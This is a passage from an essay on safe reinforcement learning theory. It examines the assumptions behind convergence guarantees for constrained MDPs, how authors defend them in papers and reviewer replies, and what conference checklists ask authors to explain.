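Such a table can come arbitrarily close to any policy, so it has no approximation error. The 1/√T rate mentioned in the introduction is for these tables and doesn't depend on the number of states or actions, but the table grows with both. An agent that sees 100 black-or-white pixels has about 10³⁰ possible states, far too many for a table. For policies with fewer parameters, Ding and colleagues prove convergence only up to a function-approximation error.

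In their reply to the NeurIPS 2020 reviewers, they described softmax as a "warm-up" for studying algorithms and a way to interpret the approximation error in the general case. They added that the error can be zero if the class is rich enough, and that their result is in any case stronger than "folklore stationary-point results". A stationary point is a policy that no small change of parameters improves to first order, and it may be far worse than the best policy. A bound on the distance from the best policy is more informative if the error term is small. The warm-up defence is also fair, since the paper doesn't present the softmax result as one about neural networks.

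The same reply explains why the approximate case is harder. An ordinary policy gradient weights each state by how often the current policy visits it. If the current policy visits a state 0.1% of the time and the best policy would spend half its time there, the learner improves its behaviour in that state very slowly. The ratio between the two frequencies, here 500, is a distribution-mismatch ratio. The natural policy gradient divides by the Fisher matrix, which measures how strongly the action probabilities respond to the parameters and contains the same visit frequencies. For a softmax table they cancel, and the update becomes

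new π(a|s) ∝ π(a|s) · exp(η A(s,a)/(1−γ)),

where the advantage A(s,a) is how much better action a is than the policy's average in state s.

With fewer parameters, the learner can't set the policy separately in each state. It has to fit the advantages with a limited function, using the states it visits. Suppose the squared error is 1 in the rare state and 0 everywhere else. The average is 0.001 over the current policy's visits but 0.5 over the best policy's visits, which is 500 times as large. This ratio matters only when the approximation is imperfect, because an error of zero stays zero when multiplied by 500.

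In the later version of the paper, Ding and colleagues acknowledge that the 2020 notion of approximation error is "often challenging to control in modern machine learning". They now split it into an estimation error, which comes from fitting with limited data and shrinks with more data, and a transfer error, which more data does not reduce because it comes from applying the best fit on one distribution of states to another.

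### What recent theorems still assume

At NeurIPS 2024, Mondal and Aggarwal, in *Sample-Efficient Constrained Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization*, greatly reduced the amount of data that such methods need. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, their algorithm takes (1−γ)⁻⁷ε⁻² samples, where ε is now the permitted error in reward and constraint violation. The best earlier result in their comparison was (1−γ)⁻⁸ε⁻⁴. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, which is 1% of the highest possible value, the number falls from a trillion to a billion. The assumptions about the policy class remain:

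- Some policy in the class is strictly safe, which is stronger than assuming that some policy of any kind is.
- The logarithms of the action probabilities change smoothly with the parameters, and their gradients have a bounded size.
- The mean squared error of the fit to A(s,a)/(1−γ), over the state-action pairs that the optimal policy visits, is at most ε_bias for every θ and λ.
- The Fisher matrix has no eigenvalue below some μ_F > 0 for any θ. This condition is called Fisher non-degeneracy.

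The error ε_bias is an average, so assuming it is small is weaker than assuming the error is small in every state. But more training does not remove it, and it adds √ε_bias to the bound on the average gap in the Lagrangian. For γ = 0.99, a typical error of 0.01 in the advantages makes √ε_bias equal to 1, which is 1% of the highest possible value. Mondal and Aggarwal argue that one can assume ε_bias is negligible for neural networks with many parameters.

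A guarantee for the final policy makes this harder to take for granted. Mondal and Aggarwal (2024), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of General Parameterized Policies in Constrained MDPs*, prove that the final policy's reward gap and violation are of order ε + ε_bias^(1/6). Ignoring constants, the sixth root requires a far smaller ε_bias:

| Permitted contribution of the policy class | Largest ε_bias if the bound contains √ε_bias | Largest ε_bias if the bound contains ε_bias^(1/6) |
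|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.01 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻¹² |

Fisher non-degeneracy also fails for the usual examples of rich policy classes. In a softmax table, adding the same number to every parameter of a state leaves the policy unchanged, so the Fisher matrix has an eigenvalue of zero. An ordinary neural network with a hidden layer has the same problem when all the weights leaving a hidden unit are zero, because changing the weights that enter the unit then has no effect on the policy. The first Mondal and Aggarwal paper cites a concrete set of policies that satisfies the smoothness, bias and Fisher assumptions, so these assumptions do not contradict one another. But softmax tables and large networks can't be used to defend the Fisher condition, even if they are used to defend a small ε_bias.

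A class may satisfy the condition only with a very small μ_F, and the proof contains a term proportional to 1/μ_F². Suppose the agent on the path has a single softmax parameter, which sets the probability p of staying on the path. The Fisher matrix is then the number p(1−p), which is about 0.005 when the agent steps off with probability 0.005, so 1/μ_F² is about 40,000. If the class also allows the agent to step off with probability 0.0005, 1/μ_F² rises to about four million.

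For average reward, Xu and colleagues likewise assume smooth and bounded policy gradients, in addition to the finite mixing time discussed earlier.

### Measuring the error on visited states

The worst-case ε of Paternain and colleagues is almost impossible to measure, since it covers every policy and every state. Their proof can work with less. For a particular reference policy π and its approximation π_θ, the same steps show that the total difference between the occupation measures is at most

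(1/(1−γ)) · Σ_s d(s) Σ_a |π(a|s) − π_θ(a|s)|,

where d(s) is the discounted share of time that either one of the two policies spends in state s. Suppose a network matches the reference policy everywhere except in one state, where it always chooses the wrong action, and the agent spends 0.001% of its time there. The maximum error is 2, but the average is 0.00002. For γ = 0.99, the bound is 0.002 instead of 200.

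An experimenter can estimate this average by running the trained agent and comparing its action probabilities with those of the reference policy in each state it reaches. The reference could be an exact solution of a small version of the problem, or a planner that is too slow to use in operation. Rare states still require long tests. If each step has a 1 in 100,000 chance of landing in the bad state, the experimenter needs about 300,000 steps for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The comparison must also cover the values of λ that training will use, because each can lead the agent to different states.

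For large problems there may be no good reference policy, but an experimenter can partly measure the fitting error in the newer theorems without one. The learner already fits the advantages during training, so the experimenter can estimate the error on held-out data from states the agent visits. The theorems depend on the error in states the optimal policy visits, which nobody can sample directly. States that a competent human operator visits are a possible substitute. If the error is 0.001 on the agent's states and 0.5 on the operator's, the network fits the advantages well only in states the agent visits.

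## How an unrealistic assumption can be defended

Authors defend these six assumptions with a small number of arguments, and the same ones recur in papers and in replies to reviewers:

- convention: other papers assume the same thing;
- necessity: a counterexample shows that the result fails without the assumption;
- relaxation: a weaker version gives nearly the same result;
- domain fact: the assumption is true wherever people will use the method;
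- negligible error: if the assumption is false, the conclusion changes only a little;
- first step: a simple case has to come before the general one;
- success in experiments: the method works even where the assumption is false.

Some of these arguments justify making an assumption in a theorem, and others justify applying the theorem. If a counterexample shows that a result fails without ergodicity, the theorem has to assume ergodicity or something else that rules out the counterexample. But to apply the theorem to a particular robot, a user still needs evidence that the robot's environment is ergodic.

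### Defending a positive baseline

The published author reply for a safe-bandit paper at NeurIPS 2020 uses several of these defences. A bandit problem has no states to move between. In each round, the learner picks an action, receives a noisy reward, and gradually works out which actions are best. In this paper, the system already has a strategy, called the baseline, and the learner's expected reward in every round must be at least a fraction 1 − α of the baseline's. The analysis also assumes that the baseline's reward exceeds some positive number. The authors told a reviewer that their proofs depend on this assumption, but that they expect it to hold in practical systems. The baseline is the system's current strategy, so it should have been earning some positive reward.

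The role of the requirement is easy to work out. When the learner has to be cautious, it blends the baseline action, with weight 1 − ρ, and a random direction, with weight ρ. At worst the random direction earns −S, where S bounds the size of the unknown reward parameters. If the baseline earns r, the blend is sure to be acceptable as long as

ρ ≤ αr / (S + r).

With α = 0.1 and S = 1, the random part can have a weight of 0.033 when r is 0.5, but only 0.005 when r is 0.05. When r is 0, the learner cannot explore this way. Assuming r > 0 is another form of strict feasibility, because the baseline earns r and the requirement is (1 − α)r, so the margin is αr, which is positive only if r is.

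Defending the assumption as a fact about the domain works well when the reward counts clicks or sales, and the system's owner can check it in past records. The defense is less convincing when rewards can be negative. Suppose the reward is profit on a scale from −1 to 1, and the current strategy loses 0.2. A requirement to earn at least 90% of the current strategy's reward then sets the minimum at −0.18, which the current strategy itself doesn't reach. Rescaling profit to run from 0 to 1 turns the current strategy's reward into 0.4 and makes the assumption true. But the minimum is then 0.36, which permits a loss of 0.28 on the original scale. A designer can usually satisfy the assumption by rescaling, but this changes what the requirement means.

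In their reply, the authors defend other assumptions in other ways. The learner has to know bounds on quantities such as S, which they call a standard requirement for linear bandits. They say that rather loose bounds are enough and that their theorem shows how much looseness worsens the result. The set of actions must contain a ball of radius 1, but a smaller ball would also work after a small change to the formulas. The learner would then explore in smaller steps. The authors decided that an upper limit on expected reward was inessential and promised to remove it.

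### Convention

Another NeurIPS 2020 paper presents SPIN, an algorithm for environments that change over time. SPIN forecasts a new policy's performance and runs a safety test on the forecast before using the policy. The paper assumes that a policy's performance over time is a weighted sum of known functions of time. The authors told a reviewer that they had formalised an assumption that an earlier reinforcement learning paper had made implicitly, and that assumptions of this type are popular in time-series research.

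Stating a hidden assumption openly is useful, but the assumption's popularity is not evidence that a particular system changes in the way it describes. A citation can supply a reason for the assumption only if the earlier paper gave one. *Pay no attention to the model behind the curtain* (Stark, 2023) describes "ungrounded" models, which have little or no scientific connection to what they are supposed to explain. People may use such models because they are convenient, customary or familiar, even when the phenomena obviously violate the models' assumptions.

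*An Incomplete Theory for RL*, a blog post on open problems in reinforcement learning theory, gives an example from a related part of the field. Many algorithms estimate the value of each action by starting with a guess and repeatedly replacing it with the immediate reward plus the guessed value of what comes next. Theorems about these algorithms typically assume Bellman completeness, which means that if the learner can represent a guess, it can also represent the updated guess.

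Adding a function to the class can make the completeness assumption false. Suppose there is one state, the reward is 1 per step and the discount factor is 0.5, so the true value is 2 and the update turns a guess v into 1 + 0.5v. A class containing only the value 2 is complete, because the update maps 2 to itself. Adding 0 makes the class incomplete, because the update maps 0 to 1, which is not in the class. Yet practitioners routinely use larger networks in the hope of better results. The post calls the assumption strange for this reason and says it probably doesn't hold in practice even approximately, but reports that researchers widely consider it standard.

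Convention is the weakest of the seven defences on its own. It provides no information about the environment, whether the proof needs the assumption, or what happens when the assumption fails. Critics have had more chances to challenge a common assumption, but this counts in its favour only if someone has looked for a counterexample.

The reply to another reviewer contains better arguments for SPIN's assumption. A practitioner can run a goodness-of-fit test on past data before using the method. The usual assumption that nothing changes is a special case of SPIN's, equivalent to fitting a horizontal line, so SPIN assumes less than the methods it is meant to replace. In a simulated recommender system, at the slowest of three speeds of change, SPIN violated its safety requirement 4.7% of the time, compared with 19.8% for a version that assumed no change and 37.6% for one without a safety test.

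Assuming less doesn't always make a forecast safer, though. Suppose a policy earns 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 in four successive periods. A fitted straight line predicts 1.0 for the next period, and a horizontal line predicts 0.5. If the policy must earn at least 0.7 and its performance falls to 0.5, the straight line, which assumes less, leads to approving an unsafe policy, while the horizontal line leads to rejecting it. The paper claims only that following an overall pattern is likely to be better than ignoring it, and its experiments support that.

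### Whether the result needs the assumption

An assumption may be necessary for a result, or only for a particular proof of it. In the safe-bandit reply, the authors point to the step in their proofs that uses a positive baseline. That shows where they used the assumption, but another algorithm might not need it. Showing that the result itself needs the assumption requires an environment where the assumption is false and every algorithm, or at least the one in question, fails.

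*An Incomplete Theory for RL* asks whether a learner could do without Bellman completeness if its class contains the true value function and some single distribution over states covers everything the policies might visit. The question is open in the ordinary case, where the learner acts but can't go back to earlier states, though a 2024 paper conjectures that these weaker conditions are not enough. The same paper showed that they are enough when the learner can return to states it has already seen and try again from there. Two other papers have shown that the analogous conditions are not enough when the learner has only a fixed data set. A counterexample in one setting therefore does not justify assuming Bellman completeness in another.

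Impossibility results also tend to justify making some assumption rather than a specific one. The two-action example in the section on irreversible mistakes showed that no agent can reliably avoid traps without prior knowledge, so a theorem about avoiding permanent harm has to assume something. But it doesn't have to assume that every mistake can be undone. It could instead assume a reliable mentor, a safety filter or an accurate prior belief.

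If an assumption is necessary, a paper cannot be faulted for making it. But this is bad news for anyone whose environment violates the assumption, because no better proof will help them.

### Three ways to read one assumption

Economists have argued about unrealistic assumptions for a long time. In a 1953 essay, Milton Friedman maintained that one should judge a theory by its predictions and not by the realism of its assumptions. Philosophers still disagree about exactly what the essay claims, but its best-known line holds that the more significant a theory is, the more unrealistic its assumptions are. Musgrave (1981), in *‘Unreal Assumptions’ in Economic Theory*, replied that Friedman had failed to distinguish three types of assumption:

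- a negligibility assumption states that some factor has hardly any effect on what the theory is about;
- a domain assumption states where the theory applies;
- a heuristic assumption simplifies the development of the theory.

The sentence "we assume that the chain is ergodic" can mean three different things. As a negligibility assumption, it means that any states the agent can't leave hardly affect the result. As a domain assumption, it means that the theorem covers only ergodic environments, which may or may not be common. As a heuristic assumption, it is a temporary simplification that a more general theorem will later remove.

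These readings need different evidence. The negligibility reading needs a bound on the effect of rare traps. The domain reading needs no evidence from the author, but users must show that their own environment qualifies, as the queue's designer could from its transition probabilities. The heuristic reading needs the later theorem, and until it exists nobody should apply the result outside the simple case. Authors seldom say which reading they intend, so it's easy to defend an assumption as a restriction on the theorem and then ignore the restriction when applying the theorem.

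### When a small violation has a small effect

*The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (Levins, 1966) describes modellers who start from general equations they know to be unrealistic, hoping that small deviations from realism will cause only small deviations in the conclusions. In safe reinforcement learning, this hope is reasonable for some assumptions and badly wrong for others.

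The size of a violation is little guide to its effect until someone has worked out how the conclusion depends on the violated assumption. If the inner loop of a primal-dual method stops within 0.01 of the best Lagrangian value instead of reaching it exactly, the guaranteed main reward falls by 0.01. But if the delivery robot on the direct route has a 0.01 chance of permanent destruction per trip instead of none, its long-run average reward falls from nine points per step to zero. Reducing the risk to one in a million gives the robot a much longer useful life but leaves that average at zero.

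Levins also gives an example of a sound argument from negligible error. Haldane, Fisher and Wright, the founders of mathematical population genetics, wanted to know whether weak natural selection could account for evolutionary change. They assumed a constant environment, although they knew that environments vary. If the strength of selection varies between 0.001 and 0.01, its effects lie between those of constant selection at the two values, so working out both constant cases also answers the question for the varying one. A safety engineer could argue in the same way about a quantity that drifts between known limits, but would first have to show that its effects are most extreme at those limits.

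A relaxation is more convincing because the author proves a theorem under the weaker assumption instead of arguing that one probably exists. Readers then have to compare the two theorems' conclusions. For example, the long-epoch version of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' theorem keeps the requirements intact but weakens the bound on the main reward. A relaxation may also leave out the troublesome cases, since long epochs don't help an agent that can never reach its new destination.

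### Simple cases first

Defending an unrealistic assumption as a first step is often fair, because most theories begin with simple cases. The defence is strongest when the same paper also gives a more general result, as in Ding and colleagues' paper, which uses the softmax case as a warm-up. Readers can then see which parts of the simple result still hold.

The defence can also stop working over time, because for Levins, whether a simplification is legitimate depends on the state of the science as well as on the facts. Assuming a constant environment was acceptable while biologists were asking whether weak selection could matter, but it became useless once they wanted to know how populations respond to change. Similarly, a theorem about averages over an infinite run is a reasonable first answer to whether a primal-dual method can find safe behaviour at all, but it doesn't help someone who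 asks whether a robot is safe while it learns.

An assumption defended by a lack of proof techniques can also lose that defence when new proofs appear. Before anyone had analysed methods that change λ after every policy step, an author could reasonably have studied a fixed λ. Several such analyses now exist, so a new paper that holds λ fixed in its proof but changes it in its algorithm needs another justification.

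### Agreement between models

An author who can't justify any one assumption may be able to show that several different assumptions lead to the same conclusion. Levins recommends treating a problem with several models that make different simplifications but share a biological core. He summarises the idea as "our truth is the intersection of independent lies," and calls a result on which the models agree a robust theorem.

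Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober criticised robustness analysis in 1993. Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, restates their argument as three cases. If one of the models is true and they all imply a result R, then R is true. If all of them are false, their agreement does not make R true. If nobody knows whether any of them is true, their agreement does not prove R either. According to *Robustness Analysis* (2006), which defends the practice, Orzack and Sober considered it a nonempirical form of confirmation that works only in unusual circumstances.

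Levins answers that a model is usually partly true. Let C be the core that all the models share, and let V₁, V₂ and so on be the parts that differ. If C combined with each V implies a result R, and the Vs cover every possibility, C alone implies R. If the Vs cover only a wide range of possibilities, he is willing to conclude that C usually implies R. He concedes that this is not very exciting as mathematics but thinks it may be good biology.

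Orzack and Sober's objection is stronger when applied to a safety theorem. Two proofs of R, one from assumption A and one from assumption B, show that R holds in every environment that satisfies A or B. They don't show whether R holds in an environment that satisfies neither, and a designer needs to know whether it holds in one particular environment, not in the usual case.

Theorems in this field reach similar conclusions for ergodic environments, weakly communicating ones and tasks that reset after each episode, but for different algorithms, so their shared core is also smaller than it looks. Their agreement shows that some method works in each kind of environment, but the designer still has to know which kind applies to choose the method. The two theorems of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues come closer to what Levins had in mind, because they use the same algorithm and differ only in the sampling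 assumption.

Models can also agree because they share a mistake. Levins gives the example of a claim that species with a higher rate of increase r have smaller average populations. The claim follows from the logistic equation, in which a population grows towards a limit K, and the biologist Leigh also derived it from a predator-prey model. But in both models a high r also makes a population crash faster when it is above its limit, an effect nobody had intended r to have. The result can reverse if we add a term −px to the logistic equation, where x is the population and p is the rate of deaths from an outside predator. The population then settles at K(1 − p/r), which rises with r. With K = 1,000 and p = 0.1, it settles at 500 for r = 0.2 and 800 for r = 0.5.

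Agreement among many theorems about primal-dual methods is no evidence about problems without a safety margin, because nearly all of those theorems assume one.

### Judging a guarantee by its predictions

Appealing to successful experiments is the defence closest to Friedman's. By his standard, the 100 successful runs reported by Calvo-Fullana and colleagues support their theorem even though its sampling assumption was false.

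That standard works well for choosing an algorithm. If a theorem with unrealistic assumptions suggests an update rule, and the rule performs well in the environments where people want to use it, the theorem was useful. Engineers who can tolerate failures, for example because they train in a simulator, can try the rule and keep it if it works.

Defending an unrealistic assumption by testing its results works much less well for a guarantee, because people want to rely on a guarantee before they have seen the outcome. To be 95% confident from tests alone that a robot fails in fewer than one run in a million, an engineer needs about three million runs without a failure. After that many runs, the tests justify the confidence and the theorem adds little. If a failure destroys the robot or injures someone, the engineer can't run the tests at all.

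A theorem is valuable here because people can test its assumptions instead of its conclusion. The designer of the queue, for instance, can establish ergodicity without running the controller. People lose this advantage if they follow Friedman's advice not to worry about whether the assumptions are true. His defence can therefore support a method inspired by a theorem, but not the theorem's guarantee.

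Experiments can still support a guarantee indirectly. If a theorem predicts that violations shrink in proportion to 1/√T, a researcher can check for this trend in short, harmless runs. If the trend appears, there is some reason to expect it to continue in longer runs of the same kind, but not in an environment with a trap that the short runs never reached.

Unrealistic assumptions do not weaken a counterexample. The claim that training at the optimal dual variables always yields a safe policy covers every CMDP, so the two-state left-right example refutes it, however artificial that example is. Levins likewise notes that modellers usually begin with very simple models when they want to show that a common-sense expectation may be wrong.

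### From bookshelf to application

In *Chameleons*, Pfleiderer (2020) calls a model a chameleon if its assumptions have a dubious connection to the real world but people still apply its conclusions to the economy without enough criticism. The causes he lists include appeals to what is "standard in the literature" and the belief that one shouldn't judge a model by its assumptions.

*Chameleon Models and Their Dangers* (Foss, 2014) reprints a passage in which Pfleiderer explains how unrealistic assumptions are defended. An economist, Q, publishes a model that yields conclusion X. Others write that "Q shows that X", which is short for "Q shows that X follows from certain assumptions", and some readers begin to treat X as a plausible statement about the world. If a sceptic questions the assumptions, defenders may reply that all models are unrealistic, or that X is an empirical matter and should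 be taken seriously until tests reject it.

A safety theorem could easily lose its assumptions when people restate it. "Primal-dual methods converge to safe policies" is shorthand for a result that assumes bounded rewards, the existence of a strictly safe policy, a well-behaved Markov chain and a rich enough policy class. Without those assumptions, it becomes a claim about any robot that runs such a method. If its defenders won't doubt that claim until a robot fails, someone has to suffer the failure first.

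Pfleiderer's remedy is to pass models through a reality filter before taking them seriously for policy or even for empirical testing. Hatcher and Minford (2023), in *Chameleon models in economics*, argue that economists should instead test such models rigorously. This seems reasonable for an economic model with plenty of past data, because a failed test on old data hurts nobody. But for a robot that will work among people, any assumption whose failure could cause permanent damage has to pass the filter before it is tested. The two approaches are compatible for milder failures, such as a network controller carrying a little less traffic than promised.

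### Criteria for a reasonable assumption

Four criteria follow from these arguments.

1. *Someone can check the assumption before relying on the guarantee, without risking the harm that the guarantee is about.* Otherwise the guarantee offers no advantage over trying the method and seeing what happens.
2. *The result needs it.* An assumption that the author could drop excludes environments for no reason.
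3. *The conclusion degrades gradually when the assumption fails.* Most checks involve measurement error, so an assumption that has to hold exactly is hard to rely on even after a careful check. This matters less for something like a step size, which one can read from the code.
4. *The assumption does not presuppose the safety that the theorem is meant to deliver.*

The last criterion needs care, because a theorem about safety has to assume something related to safety. A useful test is to suppose that the assumption is true and ask how much of the safety claim remains to be proved. If the assumption is that a policy for driving a racing car slowly and safely is available, nearly all of the claim remains, because the theorem must still show that the car will be safe at speed. By contrast, *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* assumes that every local minimum of the constraint cost satisfies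 the constraint, so once the method has converged to one, nothing about the final policy's safety remains to be proved.

The table applies the criteria to the six assumptions.

| Assumption | Can someone check it safely in advance? | Does the result need it? | Does the conclusion degrade gradually? | Does it presuppose safety? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A strictly safe policy exists | Often, by finding one; harder when requirements compete | Yes for bounding λ⋆; no for a zero duality gap in finite problems | Yes as the margin shrinks, but with no margin λ may grow forever | Only to the extent that the learner must be given such a policy |
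| λ stays fixed | Yes, from the code; uniqueness of the best policy is harder to check | No, since proofs exist for changing λ | Yes for small errors in an inner loop; no when policies tie | Yes, if the author takes for granted that the policy trained at λ⋆ is safe |
| λ changes slowly | Yes for the step sizes; rarely for a unique and smoothly changing best policy | No, since some methods use a single step size | Partly: a faster λ makes the policy lag more, but ties can prevent convergence at any speed | Not by itself, but one proof adds the assumption about local minima |
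| Every policy settles into a stable pattern | Yes in simple systems, from the transition probabilities | Not at full strength, though the proven rates are often slower without it | Yes as mixing slows down; no once a second recurrent set appears | Yes, if permanent damage is one of the harms to avoid |
| Every mistake can be undone | Rarely, because a trial may cause the damage | No, but something has to replace it | No | Yes |
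| The policy class is rich enough | Partly, in states the agent visits | Some limit on the error is needed, but not in every state | Yes, but the factor 1/(1−γ) can make the loss large | Only if the class must contain a strictly safe policy |

The assumption that every mistake can be undone does worst, failing all four criteria. The assumptions that a strictly safe policy exists and that the policy class is rich do best. But an assumption can do well in the table and still be too strict in practice. In an earlier example, the policy class had to match every policy to within about two parts in a million, which no check on a real network could confirm. An author who defends richness as a gradual condition should also work out how small the error has to be for the problem at hand.

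The results also suggest which defence to look for in each case. Researchers who assume a strictly safe policy exists can usually name one, so they can defend the assumption as a fact about the domain. For a fixed or slowly changing λ, the natural defence is to relax the assumption, because researchers control the algorithm and can extend the proof to cover what it actually does. For a rich policy class, they can measure the error and bound its effect.

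Only a fact about the domain can justify the assumption that every mistake can be undone. The assumption holds for a simulator that the experimenter can reset. It also holds for a warehouse robot if a technician can repair anything the robot might break, but not if the robot could injure the technician.

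## What is lost when an assumption goes unexplained

A designer can check an assumption only after learning what it means and how the proof uses it. Suppose a warehouse robot starts in a loading bay and leaves through a one-way door. Its designer finds a theorem that begins "Assume that the CMDP is ergodic". The warehouse is not ergodic under the definition that Arda and Eryilmaz use, because the robot can't return to the bay, but it may still be ergodic under the textbook definition that Baumann and colleagues quote. The bay is harmless if the proof only needs a long-run average that doesn't depend on the starting point. But if the algorithm has to visit every state many times, it can't do so unless the designer deletes the bay from the list of states.

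A mathematician needs only a definition of the assumption to check the proof, but without an explanation, the robot's designer can't tell whether the theorem applies. Some designers will ignore the theorem. Others will trust it and place more confidence in the robot's software than the proof justifies.

### Three ways to leave an assumption unexplained

Authors may leave an assumption implicit, state it without a reason, or explain it in the body of the paper but drop it from the abstract or the experiments.

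Implicit assumptions are the hardest for readers to deal with because nothing tells them that there is something to check. Ding and colleagues, for example, mentioned in the reply that NeurIPS published that they had used ergodicity implicitly. Calling an algorithm "safe" can also leave an assumption unstated. In a reply published by NeurIPS in 2019, researchers acknowledged that their safe reinforcement learning algorithm does not guarantee safe exploration during training. Their proof shows that the policies converge to the acceptable region, and it uses Slater's condition to complete the last step. Anyone who trains a physical machine this way therefore assumes that violations during training do no lasting damage.

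*Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) uses Marvin Minsky's term "suitcase words" for words that pack together several meanings, such as "interpretability" and "generalization". Two papers may use such a word for different concepts and still seem to discuss the same thing. "Ergodic" and "Slater's condition" are similar cases. The two meanings of "Slater's condition" led a reviewer to suspect Paternain and colleagues of circular reasoning.

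Stating an assumption without a reason is a smaller fault. For example, the conference slides for *Learning General Parameterized Policies for Infinite Horizon Average Reward Constrained MDPs* state "Assumption 1: The MDP is ergodic", then mention the unique stationary distribution and define the mixing time. This gives readers some idea of how the proof uses ergodicity, but not of which environments are ergodic. Slides leave little room for reasons, so the paper itself may give one.

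Calling an assumption "mild" can take the place of justifying it. In *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, Stradi, Castiglioni and colleagues use the word for their assumption that a strictly safe policy exists and that the learner knows it. They do state the assumption in the abstract, next to the result that needs it. Under this assumption, their algorithm satisfies the constraints in every episode with high probability, but without it they prove only that the total violation grows more slowly than the number of episodes. An assumption that makes this much difference should come with an argument, even a short one about which systems have a known safe policy.

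A few sentences of explanation can be enough to help a designer evaluate an assumption. In a 2020 reply that NeurIPS published, researchers working on CMDPs defended a "loop-free" assumption, under which an agent can't return to a state within the same episode. They called it standard, but they also named the lemma that depends on it, which bounds the distance between the occupation measure the learner chooses and the true one. They suggested that a weaker condition might be enough, namely that the process returns to a fixed state under any policy. A designer can make any task with fixed-length episodes loop-free by adding the step number to the state, so 100 locations and 50 steps become 5,000 states. Because the researchers named the lemma, the designer can check whether its bound is still useful with 50 times as many states.

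Abstracts can also leave out a paper's assumptions. The abstract of *Learning General Parameterized Policies for Infinite Horizon Average Reward Constrained MDPs* (2024) says that lost reward and constraint violation both grow like T^(4/5), but it doesn't mention ergodicity. Someone who reads only the abstract could think the result covers a robot that can break. An abstract has room for such conditions. Xu and colleagues use theirs to explain how their result depends on knowing the mixing time, and the abstract of *ReLOAD* states that existing algorithms have no last-iterate guarantee.

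Authors may leave an assumption unexplained even when they are given a dedicated space to explain it. In Reinforcement Learning Journal's *RLJ 2025 CoverPages* (2025), each contribution has a line headed "Context". The entry for one paper on games between large populations lists convergence "under suitable conditions" as a contribution and gives the context as "None", although it refers to a theorem.

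Experiments can also drop an assumption, as those in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* did with the step-size conditions. When a paper contains both a theorem and a successful experiment, readers may assume that the theorem explains the success. They need to be told which of the theorem's conditions the experiment met.

### How a theorem lends authority

Lipton and Steinhardt use the economist Paul Romer's word "mathiness" for writing that mixes formal and informal claims without making clear how they relate. Lipton recalls that early in his PhD, an experienced colleague told him that a paper needed more equations. The colleague was describing what tends to convince reviewers, not recommending it as good practice.

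One result is what "Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship" calls a spurious theorem, which makes an empirical paper look more authoritative without supporting its main claims. Its best-known example is in the paper that introduced Adam, a widely used method for training neural networks. That paper includes a convergence theorem for convex problems, although it is mainly about nonconvex ones, and other researchers later found the proof to be incorrect. Adam still worked well in experiments, so the theorem can't have been the justification for using it.

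Steinhardt also gives an example from his own work, a discussion of "staged strong Doeblin chains" that had limited relevance to the algorithm he was proposing. Strong Doeblin chains are Markov chains with a fixed minimum chance of restarting at each step, which makes them converge quickly to a stationary distribution. They are therefore closely related to the ergodic chains in safe reinforcement learning theorems.

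The essay doesn't establish how common the problem is. Lipton and Steinhardt chose their examples to start a discussion, say they don't offer a full or balanced view, and add that a paper isn't bad just because it has one of these patterns. None of their examples of mathiness is a safety theorem. Also, most theorems on CMDPs are about the algorithm their paper proposes or a close relative, so calling them "spurious" would be too harsh. The more common problem in safe reinforcement learning is that a correct theorem leads readers to infer something it doesn't imply.

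Two NeurIPS meta-reviews, in which a senior reviewer sums up the discussion of a paper, contain warnings about this. *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) deals with protecting safe learning algorithms against adversarial attacks. Its meta-reviewer suggested telling casual readers that a mathematical safety guarantee does not replace the safety requirements of the domain. A diabetes treatment, for instance, would still need medical oversight. In the other meta-review, a reviewer worried about a guarantee that holds with high probability at each time step. As with the delivery robot, a small risk at each step adds up over a long run.

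### What NeurIPS asks authors to explain

The checklist that NeurIPS requires with every paper submitted in 2026 already addresses all three faults. Its theory question asks for "the full set of assumptions", which rules out implicit ones. Its limitations question asks authors to point out strong assumptions and to consider "how these assumptions might be violated in practice and what the implications would be". The NeurIPS (2022) guidelines made this request about violated assumptions in almost the same words. The claims question requires important assumptions to appear in the abstract or introduction.

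Authors can easily satisfy the checklist without explaining much. They answer yes, no or not applicable, and justify the answer in one or two sentences. If a paper lists "the CMDP is ergodic" and proves its theorem correctly, its authors can answer yes to the question on theory. Reviewers treat the answers as one factor among several, and a "no" is generally not grounds for rejection.

According to NeurIPS (2026), however, reviewers of theory papers should also weigh assumptions against the novelty of the result and the "standard norms of the existing literature". An author can therefore defend ergodicity to reviewers by pointing out that other papers assume it, which is the weakest of the defences in the previous section. This is a sensible way to compare papers, but it does not help a robot's owner judge whether the assumption holds for that robot.

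Prompting authors to explain their assumptions may help a little. NeurIPS tested a language model that checked papers against the 2024 checklist, and *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant* (2024) reports that over 70% of the authors surveyed said they would revise their paper or their checklist answers. The survey measured intentions about the whole checklist, so it doesn't show that anyone explained an assumption better.

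Public reviews give a mixed picture of how much authors change their papers. According to the NeurIPS meta-review, the reviewers of *Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Ding et al., 2020) did not reach a consensus. One felt that the reply had not properly addressed the issues. The others shared some of the concerns but trusted the authors to fix them in the final version, and the meta-reviewer recommended acceptance on that basis. In a later, longer version, Ding and colleagues acknowledged that their 2020 analysis had left the optimality of a comparison policy "unjustified". The reviews may or may not have contributed to the correction, but readers of the conference paper didn't have it.

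The reviews of the zero-duality-gap paper by Paternain and colleagues suggest why authors may put their effort into things other than explaining assumptions. Reviewer 3 asked for experiments and raised the paper's score after the authors added a numerical section. Reviewer 1 wanted a definition of Slater's condition, but it never reached the main text. This is a single case, but reviewers can see and reward an experiment more easily than a definition.

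### The case for tolerating strong assumptions

A theorem can be useful without showing that any deployed system is safe. Reviewer 2 of the paper by Paternain and colleagues thought its main impact was "a firmer understanding of why previous approaches work", and added that it gives some idea of why primal-dual methods might fail when the policy class is not flexible enough. Neither explanation requires Slater's condition to hold for any particular robot.

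Three reviewers of *Steady State Analysis of Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) worried that the paper was mostly theoretical and wondered how to apply it. The meta-reviewer still called such papers "pivotal" for increasing understanding. NeurIPS now tells reviewers not to penalise theory papers for lacking experiments.

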